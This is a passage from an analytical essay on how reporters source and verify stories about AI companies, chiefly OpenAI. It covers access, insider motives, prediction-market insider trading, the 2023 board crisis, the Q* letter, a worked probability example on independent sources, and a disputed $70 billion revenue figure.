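Reporters often say how much interviewing a long project took, but some count people and others count interviews. Farrow and Marantz reported interviewing more than 100 people. Farrow told The Verge that the true number was well over 100 and that they had chosen to play it down. Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter, reports about 250 interviews for *The Optimist* (2025), her biography of Altman, but the number of people could be far lower if she interviewed some of them repeatedly. Hao reports about 300 interviews with some 260 people, which means that at least 220 or so gave her only one.

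According to Hendrix, about 90 of the 260 people Hao interviewed were current or former OpenAI staff, and another 40 had worked at Microsoft, Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind or the data company Scale AI. The other half included people affected by the industry, such as activists in Chile fighting a Google data centre. Hao needed them because her book covers the effects of AI companies around the world as well as events inside OpenAI. So the 260 can't all have witnessed any one event, and a book based on fewer interviews could have better sources for a particular meeting.

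Scoop reporters work much faster. Time stamps on The Information's *OpenAI's PR Challenge* show that the outlet published the news of Sam Altman's firing at 1:00pm Pacific time that day. At 1:42pm it reported that OpenAI was preparing a meeting for all its staff, and at 7:13pm that the company's leaders had split over AI safety before the firing. Six hours is rarely enough to win a stranger's trust, so reporting this fast depends heavily on people the reporter already knows. Nilay Patel, who runs The Verge, was at the Bronx Zoo with his daughter at 7pm that Friday when a source called to say that people were trying to bring Altman back. He spent the weekend on the phone reporting the story.

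Research for a long project can also help reporters cover breaking news quickly. Hao was already researching her book when the board fired Altman, and within three days she and Charlie Warzel had published an account of the crisis in The Atlantic. Willison (2023) found details in it that he had not seen reported anywhere else.

Publications such as The Information, WIRED and Sources compete to be first. Heath publishes Sources two or three times a week and promotes his scoops and exclusive interviews, including with Altman, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis. An exclusive loses much of its value if another outlet publishes it an hour earlier, which pushes reporters to publish once they have one well-placed source instead of waiting for a third. Farrow and Marantz could wait, but readers who relied on them alone would have waited more than two years for an account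 of the firing, by which time Altman had long been back in charge.

### The price of access

OpenAI gave Hao access, then cut her off after she profiled the company. In 2019 it let her spend three days inside the company, and MIT Technology Review published her profile the next year. She wrote that OpenAI professed openness but was highly secretive, and that it seemed to be turning commercial. In Democracy Now!'s *Journalist Karen Hao on Sam Altman, OpenAI & the "Quasi-Religious" Push*, she said the company then refused to talk to her for three years. The Nation (2025) reports that while she was working on her book, OpenAI's communications team invited her to interview employees at its headquarters and then withdrew the invitation. Altman would not speak to her either.

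Despite OpenAI's three-year freeze, Hao reached about 90 of its current and former staff. Some may have trusted her more because the company clearly didn't, though that is a guess. Her experience suggests that a company can keep a reporter out of its offices without keeping its people from talking to her. But Hao also had a book contract and years of contacts. A freeze that long would be harder on a reporter who has to produce a story this week and whose rivals all have access to the press office.

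Access to executives can seem harmless to the reporters who have it. In August 2025, Altman and two other OpenAI executives had dinner with ten reporters at a San Francisco restaurant. Platformer, whose writer was one of the ten, reported that the dinner was on the record except for some comments over dessert, and that for the most part the executives answered every question. The reporters got useful quotations and a better sense of the people they cover. They also learned things they had promised not to print, and had reason to hope for another invitation.

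Depending on unofficial sources can discourage critical reporting. A reporter whose three best contacts all work on one team may lose all three after publishing a harsh story about that team. The contacts don't have to complain; they can reply more slowly or take the next tip to someone else. Readers seldom see the effect, and it is difficult to prove, because it mostly consists of questions the reporter didn't ask and stories that never ran. Still, plenty of reporters with good access publish stories that their sources hate.

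Long acquaintance can also change how a reporter behaves. Patel recalled that while OpenAI's board was refusing to take calls after the firing, he warned that its case would collapse unless it explained itself, although he knew that journalists aren't supposed to advise their sources. Farrow had more than a dozen conversations with Altman during the final fact-check alone, according to WNYC Studios, and some of their talks were personal and off the record. Farrow said he felt "somewhat connected" to Altman. After hearing Altman's side, he also left out some episodes where he thought even a true detail would be sensationalist. This may have made the article fairer, or gentler than it should have been, and outsiders can't tell which.

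Interviewing the subject can also produce claims that insiders then dispute. The law firm WilmerHale investigated Altman's firing but never put its findings in writing. Farrow and Marantz asked Altman who had been briefed on them orally. He said he believed that everyone who joined the board afterwards had been. A person with direct knowledge told the reporters that this was a lie. Farrow thought the insider was right but acknowledged that Altman might have been misinformed.

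Hao's main regret about her early career is that she didn't know how to write a proper "no surprises" email, a message sent before publication that tells the subject what the story will include. She now tries to make these emails as thorough as possible because they strengthen the reporting and help with difficult sources. A company may dislike the story just as much, but it can't fairly say the reporter ambushed it.

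Hao has also watched many colleagues leave journalism for communications jobs at technology companies. Reporters who might want such a job later have one more reason to avoid antagonizing those companies.

### The argument among people who work on AI safety

Many people who work on AI safety distrust journalists. *Why Talk to Journalists*, a journalist's post on a forum for effective altruists, many of whom work in the field, tries to change their minds. It argues that people whose plans depend on companies, politicians or the public acting on AI can reach all of these groups through news stories. Stories about ChatGPT users who developed psychosis, for example, reached OpenAI's investors and employees, who could press the company to change.

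The post gives more pointed advice to employees of AI companies, some of whom justify working there by telling themselves they would blow the whistle if they had to. It argues that whistleblowing is very difficult, and harder still for someone who has never spoken to a reporter. It advises them to practise on low-stakes stories now, so that they have "one fewer excuse" later. If they don't talk to reporters, the post argues, reporters will hear mostly from company press officers and people who want AI to develop as fast as possible.

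As an example of how little it takes, the post cites a CNN story about a suicide involving ChatGPT. An unnamed former OpenAI employee told CNN that the leading companies were all "rushing as fast as they can", which linked the death to the wider race between them.

Much of the distrust goes back to a dispute that began in 2020, when New York Times reporter Cade Metz was preparing an article about Slate Star Codex, a blog popular with rationalists, an online community that has long worried about AI. The blogger, who wrote under a partial pseudonym, took the site down, saying that the newspaper planned to print his full name. Many readers found the published article unfair. Others distrust the press because articles on subjects they know well often contain mistakes. The post responds that misquotation is rarer than people think, that experienced reporters on the beat make fewer errors, and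 that even a misquoted source may have improved the article overall.

That last point won't reassure someone who has been misquoted by name, and the post gives no figures for how often this happens. Its author also benefits when more insiders talk to reporters. The CNN example is weaker than it looks because the former employee disclosed nothing about the company and gave an opinion that many outsiders already held. If one quotation can shape a story so easily, anyone who reaches the reporter first can shape it too. The post treats this as a reason for safety researchers to talk to reporters, but it is also a decent reason for them to be wary of what they read.

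The advice to practise is sound for a former employee or an academic. For someone still at an AI company, even a low-stakes call may break the company's rules on talking to the press, and the call leaves a record the employer might find. A safer way to get to know the reporter would be to start by explaining published research, with the company's permission.

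## Why insiders talk and how rival camps use the press

An insider who risks a job to talk to a reporter usually has more than one reason, and may not admit to all of them. In November 2023, unnamed people told The New York Times why Ilya Sutskever had helped remove Sam Altman from OpenAI. They said he feared that Altman was paying too little attention to the dangers of the technology. Two of them added that Sutskever objected to what he saw as his shrinking role at the company. Both could easily be true, since a researcher who thinks the company is becoming reckless will probably also mind losing influence over it.

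### What insiders want

Sources most readily cite alarm about danger as their motive. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz told WNYC Studios about an episode that had frightened people at OpenAI. Critics inside the company alleged that its leaders had considered having the United States, China and Russia bid against each other for artificial general intelligence once OpenAI had built it. Some employees threatened to quit, and one told the reporters "this is insane". OpenAI said this was one of many ideas it had considered for a time. Marantz recalled another defence, that the talk had been about giving the technology to these countries, not selling it.

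Someone who is losing an argument inside a company can also try to revive it by talking to reporters. The four people who told WIRED that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on economic harm were describing such an argument. A manager who had held back a paper because its results were weak would describe the same events differently, and would have less reason to call a reporter.

Business partners can use the press to apply pressure without an open break. In early 2026 OpenAI announced a deal with Amazon for products that let businesses build AI agents. On the same day, it reaffirmed Microsoft's exclusive rights to provide some of its models. Farrow said that Microsoft executives told the reporters "behind the scenes" that OpenAI could not honour both commitments. In public, Microsoft said only that OpenAI understood its legal obligations.

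Vanity surely plays a part too, since being the person who knows is flattering. But documented cases are hard to find, because sources don't admit to vanity and reporters have little reason to expose it in people they hope to call again.

None of these motives makes a claim false. A competitor can give a reporter a genuine contract, but the competitor's interest affects which contract the reporter sees, when it arrives and which clause the competitor points out. An honest investor could have given a reporter the $70 billion revenue figure for OpenAI and still misled readers, because they saw the total without the accounting behind it.

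### Betting on company secrets

Insiders can also make money from a secret without telling a reporter anything. On prediction markets such as Polymarket, people can bet on whether a company will release a product by a certain date, and an employee who has seen the launch schedule may know the answer. According to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*, these markets have courted people with inside information, on the theory that their bets provide a useful "signal".

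OpenAI fired an employee over prediction market bets in early 2026. Fidji Simo, who runs its applications business, told staff in an internal message that the person had used confidential information in connection with the markets. The public learned of the firing from a WIRED report, which Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* quotes at length. OpenAI did not identify the employee or the trades.

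Polymarket records trades on a public ledger under pseudonyms, so outsiders can look for patterns. Unusual Whales, a financial data company, flagged 77 suspicious positions in 60 accounts, all on events at OpenAI since March 2023. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser, 13 brand-new accounts bet a total of $309,486 on the right outcome. That is hard to explain as luck, but one person could have opened all 13 accounts, so the pattern doesn't show how many people knew.

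Another flagged bet is much weaker evidence. Two days after the board fired Altman, a new account bet that he would return, won more than $16,000 and never bet again. By then several outlets had reported that he was negotiating to come back, so anyone who read the news could have made that bet. Analysts who search for suspicious winners will also find some who guessed well.

US prosecutors have charged a Google software engineer, Michele Spagnuolo, with fraud and money laundering. *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading* (U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, May 2026) alleges that he risked about $2.75 million on Google-related Polymarket markets in seven weeks of late 2025, under the name "AlphaRaccoon", and made about $1.2 million. He allegedly used information from an internal tool with a red "Google Confidential" banner. Google put him on leave and called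 such betting "a serious breach of our policies", according to CBS News' *Google employee accused of making over $1.2M on Polymarket through insider trading*. The company also said that all its employees could use the tool, so many others could have seen the same information. In September his lawyers asked the court to dismiss the charges. He says he was just gambling, according to the headline of Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026).

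None of these cases involves a reporter. But a source who has bet on a launch date could profit from a story that moves the price, whether or not the launch happens. A reporter who receives an unsolicited tip about a release now has a reason to ask whether the source has bet on it.

### The fight over OpenAI, 17 to 22 November 2023

OpenAI's board announced on a Friday that it had removed Altman because he was "not consistently candid" with the directors, and then explained very little. Over the next five days investors, executives, employees and directors fought over whether he would return. Most of what the public learned about the fight came from anonymous sources.

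Investors wanted Altman back and wanted the directors to know the consequences of refusing. On the Saturday, Forbes published a source's account of how they hoped to bring him back: senior researchers would revolt, Microsoft would withhold computing credits, and investors might sue. By Monday, Reuters was reporting that some investors were considering a lawsuit against the board. Publicity makes such a plan more effective, because directors who read about a possible lawsuit feel pressure before anyone files one. Altman was also talking to investors and, in Farrow's paraphrase, told them that the board had fired him over something "vaporous".

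That Saturday, a source close to Altman told The Verge that the board had agreed in principle to resign but had then wavered, missing a 5pm deadline after which many employees planned to quit. The board did not resign, and on Sunday night it appointed Emmett Shear as the new interim chief executive. The source may have honestly described what Altman's side believed, but the story also made the directors look as though they had already lost. To its credit, The Verge told readers which side the source was on.

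Executives needed to hold the company together. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, wrote to staff on Saturday that the board's decision was not a response to malfeasance or to OpenAI's financial or safety practices. He blamed a "breakdown in communication". The memo reached reporters the same day. The leak helped Altman, whether or not anyone approved it, because the memo ruled out the kind of scandal that would have made his return impossible.

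Employees had money at stake because they had been about to sell shares in a tender offer that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The Information reported that Altman's firing had put the sale at risk. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees openly signed a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft unless the board resigned. In December, Business Insider cited unnamed insiders who said that OpenAI's staff had not wanted to work for Microsoft. The threat would have been much weaker if this had come out while the board was still deciding, so employees who knew how reluctant their colleagues were had a strong reason to keep quiet until Altman was back.

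The directors gave the press the least information. Business Insider reported that Sutskever had given employees two explanations. Altman had supposedly assigned two people the same project, and had told two directors different things about the same member of staff. On their own these sounded like ordinary office complaints, and many employees were furious. On Tuesday The New York Times reported that Altman had confronted one director, Helen Toner, about a research paper she had co-written that discussed OpenAI. It also reported that the board had disagreed for months about whom to appoint to its empty seats. This gave readers some history, but they could as easily conclude that the board was feuding as that the chief executive was untrustworthy.

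Without an account from the board, other theories spread, and readers could not easily rank them. Early coverage focused on a split over safety, until Shear wrote that the board had not removed Altman over any specific safety disagreement. As the crisis ended, Reuters reported on a supposed breakthrough called Q*.

Keach Hagey later reported that the directors said so little because they felt unable to reveal that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, had given them some of their most detailed evidence. She was their confidential source and still worked at the company, for the first two days as its interim chief executive. In 2024, The New York Times reported that Murati had taken questions about Altman to the board. She disputed this, saying that she had only answered when directors approached her and that she had already told Altman everything she told them.

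Much of the case against Altman therefore came out after he had won. In December 2023 The Washington Post reported that senior employees had described him to the board as psychologically abusive. Two people familiar with the directors' thinking told Time that senior leaders had approached the board about him, which was partly why the board expected the executives to support the firing. Fortune (2025), drawing on an article by Karen Hao, quoted Murati as telling staff in 2023 that she was not "comfortable about Sam leading us to AGI". A statement like that under her own name might have changed the coverage on the Saturday. It might still not have saved the board, because the employees would still have wanted their share sale and the investors would still have wanted Altman as chief executive.

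### Memos by people who became competitors

The documents that Farrow and Marantz obtained include notes and memos by two former colleagues of Altman who now run rival companies. Dario Amodei left OpenAI in 2020 and co-founded Anthropic. Sutskever left in May 2024 and started Safe Superintelligence the next month. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) mentioned the rival companies in the same sentence as the memos, and a reader might reasonably wonder whether to discount the memos because of the rivalry.

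The dates remove part of this doubt. Both men were working at OpenAI when they wrote, and neither had a competing company to promote. Sutskever finished his memos in 2023, before the firing and at least six months before he left, so a motive he acquired in 2024 can't have shaped them.

Sutskever did have other motives at the time, including the grievance about his role. According to Slashdot's *Omissions, Deceptions, Lying. The New Yorker Asks*, he compiled the material at the request of his fellow directors, with help from "like-minded colleagues". That makes it closer to a case against Altman than to a diary, and he had little reason to look for occasions when Altman told the truth. Sutskever later testified that most of his screenshots came from Murati, who has since founded a rival company as well. Amodei's notes have a different weakness. He was already in conflict with Altman, and people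 in that position sometimes keep notes because they expect to need them.

The memos are strong evidence of what the two men believed at the time and of whatever messages they copied, but weaker evidence that Altman meant to deceive anyone. Semafor reported that some directors took them as proof that he could not be trusted with his role. Marantz was more cautious, telling WNYC Studios that the memos contained no "smoking gun", only a pattern of behaviour, and that a simple revelation would have come out long before. Farrow said he finished the reporting without thinking of Altman as a villain, and believed that Altman often meant what he said when he said it. Other outlets left out much of this when they repeated the story. In Italy, Il Post's *Di Sam Altman non si fida nemmeno chi ci lavora assieme* (2026) said that the investigation described Altman as a "bugiardo cronico", a chronic liar.

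The rivalry matters more for what happened to the papers later, when someone who had kept them chose which pages to pass on and when. The New Yorker published its article in April 2026, weeks after OpenAI had taken over a Pentagon contract that Anthropic lost in its dispute over military use. By then, anyone loyal to Anthropic had more reason than in 2021 to help with an unflattering article about Altman. That is not evidence that Amodei or Sutskever supplied anything. Sutskever had compiled his memos for his fellow directors, so others had seen them too, and the reporters did not say in the interview who gave them the documents.

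The reporters also did not have to rely on competitors. Farrow estimated that a majority of their more than 100 sources had found they could not depend on what Altman told them. He added that people hardly talk about anything else after leaving a meeting with Altman. Probably many people had the same experience, and his reputation also spread and coloured how people remembered their own dealings with him.

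### Opposition research on Altman

While working on the article, Farrow and Marantz received a lot of hostile material about Altman from people who wanted them to publish it. Gizmodo's *In Letter, OpenAI Reportedly Says Elon Musk and Meta Are Coordinating ‘Attacks’* quotes their description of it. Intermediaries "directly connected to, and in at least one case compensated by, Musk" had circulated dozens of pages of research, including information on companies linked to Altman, contact details for his close associates, and interviews about his private life. One intermediary claimed that someone was tracking Altman's flights and the parties he attended.

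Farrow said he also got nearly a dozen calls from government officials, people at investment firms and rivals. Many people in the industry repeated claims about Altman's personal life as common knowledge. The reporters spent months looking into these claims and found no evidence for the most serious and persistent one, which Farrow said "appears to be untrue". They published that conclusion. Elon Musk declined to be interviewed, but his intermediaries answered some points during fact-checking.

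A reporter may hear the same rumour in one month from Washington, an investment firm and a competitor because all three sources have read the same dossier, so the repetition does not necessarily corroborate it. False claims can also help their target. Farrow thought that the invented or flimsy stories had distracted from better-founded criticism of Altman's honesty. A reader who learns that the worst rumour is baseless may well conclude that the other criticism is a smear too.

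OpenAI used the passage within hours. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, wrote to the attorneys general of California and Delaware on the day the article appeared and asked them to investigate Musk and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Russell writes in *OpenAI asks AG to investigate Elon Musk's 'anti-competitive' behavior ahead of trial* that The Sacramento Bee "obtained" the letter. CNBC also reported on it, and OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, spoke to both outlets about it.

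The letter has most of the features of an authorised leak. A company that objects to a leak does not usually provide an executive to discuss it. The word "obtained" also makes a company's complaint about its competitors sound like something a reporter uncovered. But neither outlet is known to have said who supplied the letter, and somebody in an attorney general's office could have done so.

Kwon described the magazine's findings more strongly than the reporters had, writing that The New Yorker had reported that Musk was "directing the circulation of false and wholly unfounded allegations in the press". The magazine's passage connects Musk to the intermediaries and to at least one payment, but does not establish that he directed them. Russell also went further than the passage, writing that Musk had hired investigators. Messages that emerged in March 2026 showed that Musk had asked Zuckerberg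 about bidding together for OpenAI's intellectual property, but this contact between the two competitors had nothing to do with research into Altman's private life.

Jury selection in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI was three weeks away. The article was largely about whether people could trust OpenAI's chief executive, but some of the coverage focused on Musk's conduct instead. California's attorney general said only that his office was reviewing the letter.

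### Testing a source's interest

Asking who gains from a story helps a reporter decide which claims to check most carefully. It rarely rules out a source, because nearly everyone who talks gains something. An investor describing a possible lawsuit probably knows whether investors have discussed one, but has an interest in making it sound more likely than it is. The reporter can ask whether anyone has hired a lawyer.

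The timing of a story can be revealing, but people also read too much into it. OpenAI published a set of policy proposals on the same Monday that the New Yorker article came out. In *Sam Altman, unconstrained by the truth*, Gary Marcus suspected that the company wanted to distract people from its finances, after a report that its own finance chief was worried about them. Marcus has criticised Altman for years, and he offered no evidence beyond the timing. OpenAI is in the news so often that almost anything it publishes will fall near something embarrassing. It is more useful to ask sources why they are talking now than to guess at their motives, because someone who has had a document for two years should be able to say what changed.

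To find out what a source has left out, a reporter can ask for the whole document instead of a page, and for the messages before and after the damaging one. The reporter can also ask how the other side would explain the same facts. Sources who know the subject well can usually give that explanation, even if they think it's nonsense. A source who says there isn't one may not have been close enough to events to hear it.

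The strongest check is confirmation from someone with the opposite interest. Rivals of Altman at two different companies don't provide this, because both benefit from the same story. OpenAI provided some confirmation when the reporters asked about the plan to get countries bidding for its technology. The company had reason to deny that the conversation happened, but it said the plan was one idea among many. The two sides now disagree only about how seriously OpenAI's leaders took the plan.

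## Checking what an anonymous source says

Suppose an engineer tells a reporter that an AI company has cut a safety test from four weeks to one. Knowing the engineer's motive helps the reporter guess which parts of her account she might slant, but the reporter still has to find out whether the company shortened the test.

### From a tip to a printed sentence

The reporter starts by confirming who the source is. A message from her work email would prove that she works at the company, but her employer could find it later. It is safer to look for her name on a published paper or ask someone who knows her. Her job also matters, because a member of the evaluation team knows how long a test ran, while a salesperson may know only what the company told all its staff.

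The reporter should next ask how she knows. She may have run the shorter test herself, read about it in a planning message or heard a colleague complain, and she could be honest in every case. The reporter needs to separate what she saw from what someone told her and what she worked out for herself. If a colleague told her, the colleague is the real source, and the reporter should try to reach that person. Accurate details about the office or the team show that she works there, but they don't confirm that anyone cut the test.

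A document, such as the test schedule, would make the claim less dependent on her memory, provided the reporter can authenticate it.

The reporter also needs a second source. Willison writes that reporters must confirm anything an anonymous source tells them, ideally with people who don't know each other. That is hard in AI, where everyone who ran a particular test probably knows each other. It matters more that the sources are independent, meaning that their knowledge does not trace back to the same person, document or conversation. People who read the same internal post can't confirm each other, even if they have never met. Teammates who each ran the test can both describe what they saw, although they may have compared notes.

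A reporter who asks a second source "Did they cut the test from four weeks to one?" reveals what the first source said and makes it easy to agree. If the reporter asks how long testing took this time, the second source has to supply the number.

Then the reporter contacts someone with the opposite interest, such as the manager who approved the new schedule. The manager might say that the test now takes a week because the company automated most of it. Both sides would agree on how long the test takes, and the reporter would have to find out whether the company had dropped any checks.

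Before publication, the reporter puts the specific claims to the company. If the reporter asks whether the company has weakened its safety testing, a spokesperson will probably reply that it takes safety seriously. A question about whether the test took four weeks for the last model and one week for this one is harder to avoid. A refusal to comment does not confirm the claims, and the reporter needs to read any denial carefully because a spokesperson can deny something slightly different from what the reporter asked.

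Finally, the reporter decides how strongly to word the result. If the manager and the engineer agree, the reporter can state that the company shortened the test. If only the engineer has said so, the reporter should either make clear that the story relies on one employee or wait. Outlets that repeat each other's scoops have to make the same decision. In *OpenAI tops $25 billion in annualized revenue, The Information reports* (2026), Reuters credited The Information in the headline, told readers that the outlet had one source, and said it "could not verify the report".

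### When two sources count as one

Simple arithmetic shows why independence matters. Suppose that before the engineer calls, the reporter thinks there is a 20% chance that the company cut the test. Suppose also that an insider is four times as likely to make the claim if it is true as if it is false.

Suppose 20 out of 100 such claims are true, and an insider would vouch for 80% of the true ones and 20% of the false ones. The insider would then vouch for 16 true claims and 16 false ones, so one source's support raises the probability that a claim is true from 20% to 50%. A second, independent source would vouch for 80% of those 16 true claims, or 12.8, and 20% of the 16 false ones, or 3.2. Of the 16 claims that both sources support, 12.8 are true, which is 80%.

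The same calculation is quicker with odds. A 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4. Each independent source multiplies the odds by four, so the first makes them 4 to 4 (50%) and the second makes them 16 to 4 (80%).

Now suppose that both sources heard about the test from the same colleague. The second source would repeat the colleague's claim whether or not it was true, so the probability stays at 50%. The reporter has better evidence that the colleague made the claim, but no more evidence that the claim is true. The same would apply if ten people had heard it from that colleague.

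Most real sources fall somewhere in between. If the second source has relied partly on the first, and is only 1.5 times as likely to make the claim when it is true as when it is false, the probability that the claim is true rises from 50% to 60%.

The same calculation can account for a source's interests. A manager who would be embarrassed by the story is very unlikely to confirm it if it is false. If that manager is 16 times as likely to confirm a true claim as a false one, the confirmation alone raises the probability that the claim is true from 20% to 80%, as much as two ordinary sources would. A rival who would say almost anything against the company might be only 1.25 times as likely to make a true claim as a false one, and would raise the probability to about 24%.

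Denials are evidence too. If an insider is four times as likely to deny a false claim as a true one, a single denial lowers the probability that the claim is true from 80% to 50%. A reporter who calls ten people on the team and quotes only the two who confirm the claim has left out evidence, especially if the other eight should have known about it.

Nobody can measure these ratios for a real source. But a reporter can usually find out whether two people learned something separately, and the difference between 50% and 80% is large enough to justify the extra calls.

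### What the attribution reveals

Readers see only the phrase that describes an anonymous source. Willison, a software developer who used to work at The Guardian, interpreted these phrases in the New York Times story about OpenAI's board. His readings are sensible, though he calls his understanding of the subject basic and newspapers don't all use the phrases the same way.

The clearest attributions place a source at the event, as with the three people who "were on the call" between OpenAI's executives and its directors. The Times also cited "a person involved in the conversations" for its report that senior leaders, including Ilya Sutskever, had discussed whether to remove Helen Toner from the board. Willison noted that this was a single source, whom the reporters presumably judged credible enough to rely on alone. "Involved" or "directly involved" suggests that the source had first-hand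 knowledge but also that they had a side, since people who discuss removing a director usually have a view about it.

"Familiar with the matter" is much vaguer. Two people "familiar with the exchange" told the Times that Anna Brockman, the wife of OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman, had urged Sutskever at the office to reverse course. Willison took the phrase to mean that the sources were in a position to hear about it from those directly involved. If so, both may have heard it from the same participant. But the phrase doesn't prove that a source's knowledge is second-hand. A reporter may also use "familiar with" for someone who was in the room, because a more exact description of a conversation between two people would identify the source.

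"Briefed on" normally means that somebody gave the source the information, perhaps in a meeting or a prepared summary. An investor whom the finance chief briefed on revenue may have excellent information, but five investors at the same briefing are all repeating what the finance chief said.

The Times wrote that it had "viewed" an email in which Altman complained about Toner's research paper. Willison thought the reporters had probably treated the email as a primary document and not looked for further sources. He also noticed that some sources reappear. The Times introduced two people familiar with the board's deliberations and later attributed another claim to "the two people", meaning the same pair. A long article with dozens of attributions may therefore depend on only a handful of people.

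### The letter about Q*

On 22 November 2023, just after OpenAI agreed to take Altman back, Reuters reported that several of the company's researchers had written to the board warning of a discovery that could threaten humanity. The discovery was connected to Q* (pronounced "Q-Star"), a project that had produced a model that could solve some maths problems at grade-school level.

Reuters' *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023) relied on two sources "familiar with the matter". Reuters said it could not review the letter to the board or verify what Q* could do, and that the staff who wrote the letter had not responded. Both sources described the letter and connected it to the CEO's firing, but only one described the model's results in maths. Neither specified which dangers the letter had raised.

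There also seemed to be some confirmation from inside the company. One of the sources told Reuters that Mira Murati had told staff about Q* and a letter. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that Murati had told staff what the media were about to report, without commenting on whether it was accurate. If that is right, the confirmation was circular. Reuters asked OpenAI about the letter, Murati alerted employees to the coming story, and a source then told Reuters what she had said. However, the spokesperson didn't deny that there was a letter.

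The wording of the Reuters story varied between copies. The copy carried by NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, called the letter and the algorithm "a catalyst that caused the board to oust Altman". The Jerusalem Post's copy called them "a key development ahead of" his removal, and a copy dated 24 November called them "key developments before the board's ouster". "Caused" is a much stronger claim than "before". In the first two copies the researchers "sent" the board a letter, while in the third they "wrote" one. Reuters seems to have softened its claims as it revised the story, but readers who saw only the NDTV copy would not have known this.

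The Verge's Alex Heath reported the opposite, citing a source who said that the board had never received a letter about such a breakthrough and that OpenAI's research progress had played no part in the firing. Pixel Envy's *About That OpenAI ‘Breakthrough’* pointed out that this was one source against two. A week later, the news site The Messenger found two people familiar with the board's thinking who also said that no letter had arrived. According to AllSides' *OpenAI Board Never Received Warning Letter About AI Breakthrough* (2023), they said it was unclear whether anyone had ever written one. One of them may have been Heath's source. The Information had also reported on Q*, but The Decoder noted that it did not report the letter, so it was not a third source for the letter's existence.

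With the invented numbers from the safety test, the letter would be 80% likely given two independent sources, and 50% likely once Heath's source is counted. If Reuters' sources had both heard about the letter from one colleague, the probability after counting Heath's source would be only 20%. The sources' positions also matter, because people close to the board are more likely to know what reached it and researchers are more likely to know what their colleagues wrote. Both sides could be right if the researchers wrote a letter that never reached the directors.

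Public rumour may also have influenced the sources. On Monday, two days before the Reuters story, Fast Company had published an article about a theory on X that a breakthrough was behind the crisis. Pixel Envy objected that the article's only sources were the X posts. OpenAI employees read X too, and some could have passed the theory on with more confidence than it deserved.

Later evidence settles some of this. After his return, Altman called Q* an "unfortunate leak" and declined to discuss it, which The Decoder reasonably took as indirect confirmation that the project existed. In 2026 Toner testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the board had "no one single cause" for firing Altman. She described a pattern of behaviour involving his honesty and resistance to oversight, Fortune (2026) reported. Sutskever testified that he had been considering his concerns about Altman's leadership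 for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

Q* was almost certainly real, but it was probably not the catalyst for the firing. Toner's testimony doesn't rule out that it played a small part, and Reuters' own story similarly described the letter as one factor in a longer list of grievances. Neither director's statement establishes whether the letter existed, and no copy seems to have become public.

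### The $70 billion that depended on a definition

The September 2026 report on OpenAI's revenue had a different problem, which was that it did not define its measure of revenue. *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Doubles to $3.4 Billion Since Late 2023* (Palazzolo, Woo and Efrati) reported an earlier figure that Altman had given to staff, and explained that it was one month's revenue multiplied by 12. By 2026 that explanation was no longer enough, because OpenAI and Anthropic counted sales through cloud providers differently. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) described this difference on 3 September. Mills's article for Axios 26 days later, which reported the $70 billion figure, did not say how it counted partner sales, but it compared the figure with about $65 billion for Anthropic in July.

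The article's numbers also allowed a rough check. Mills reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue had grown by more than 70% since the start of July. Dividing $70 billion by 1.7 gives about $41 billion at the start of July. But according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’*, Bloomberg and The Information had reported that the figure had passed $40 billion by mid-August. Unless it was well past $40 billion by then, OpenAI would have had to grow very little for six weeks and then by about 70% in the next six. The figures more likely counted different things. The August figure included revenue that OpenAI had stopped receiving around April, from Microsoft's sales of OpenAI models.

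If OpenAI's annualised revenue was $50 billion at the end of September, 70% growth implies about $29 billion at the start of July. That starting figure is easier to believe, and it suggests Mills' sources were right about the growth rate even though the total was misleading.

Dina compared news outlets' conflicting accounts of where the $70 billion figure came from. The Financial Times attributed it to OpenAI's investors, who wanted a direct comparison with Anthropic. Reuters reported that OpenAI had indicated the figure to investors at a separate event. A source familiar with the documents told CNN that it did not come from OpenAI. The Information traced it to one unnamed investor's estimate, made after OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said the run rate had grown 70% in the quarter.

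These accounts may be partly compatible. If Friar gave investors only the growth rate, one of them could have applied it to the $40 billion already reported in the press and got $68 billion, or "almost $70 billion". Someone at the event might then remember the figure as coming from OpenAI, while the company could truthfully say it never gave that figure. This is only a guess, since none of the outlets is known to have reported that calculation.

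The usual explanation, that someone counted partner sales in full, may be incomplete. According to the Reuters story that KSL carried, cloud providers take about 16% of what Anthropic earns through them. If OpenAI made all its sales through partners that took the same cut, adding that cut back would raise $50 billion to only about $60 billion. For the total to reach $70 billion, partners would have to take a much larger cut or sell a lot of OpenAI's products without OpenAI recording any revenue. Either is possible, particularly since the Microsoft terms changed. The sources also described OpenAI's method differently. Mills reported that OpenAI records only its share of certain partner sales, while Reuters reported that it leaves out sales through partners such as Amazon and Google.

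A source who said "$70 billion, counted the way Anthropic counts" might have been accurate, but would have misled everyone by leaving out the last five words. More sources would not have helped if they had all seen the same presentation. More coverage did not help either. The Next Web, which published Dina's article, had repeated the figure on 1 October, citing Axios. If The Information's account is correct, all the outlets that reported the figure were relying on one investor's estimate.

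The Information reported that OpenAI did not dispute the earlier figures. A company that is raising money has little reason to correct a flattering number, so its silence was weak evidence that the number was right.

On 9 October, the day after the correction, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had told investors it expected to reach $70 billion in annualized revenue by the end of the year. A reader skimming the headlines could easily have taken this forecast as support for the September story. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reported that revenue had not changed in two months. To meet the forecast, OpenAI would have to increase it by 40% in December.

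## Authenticating and publishing leaked documents

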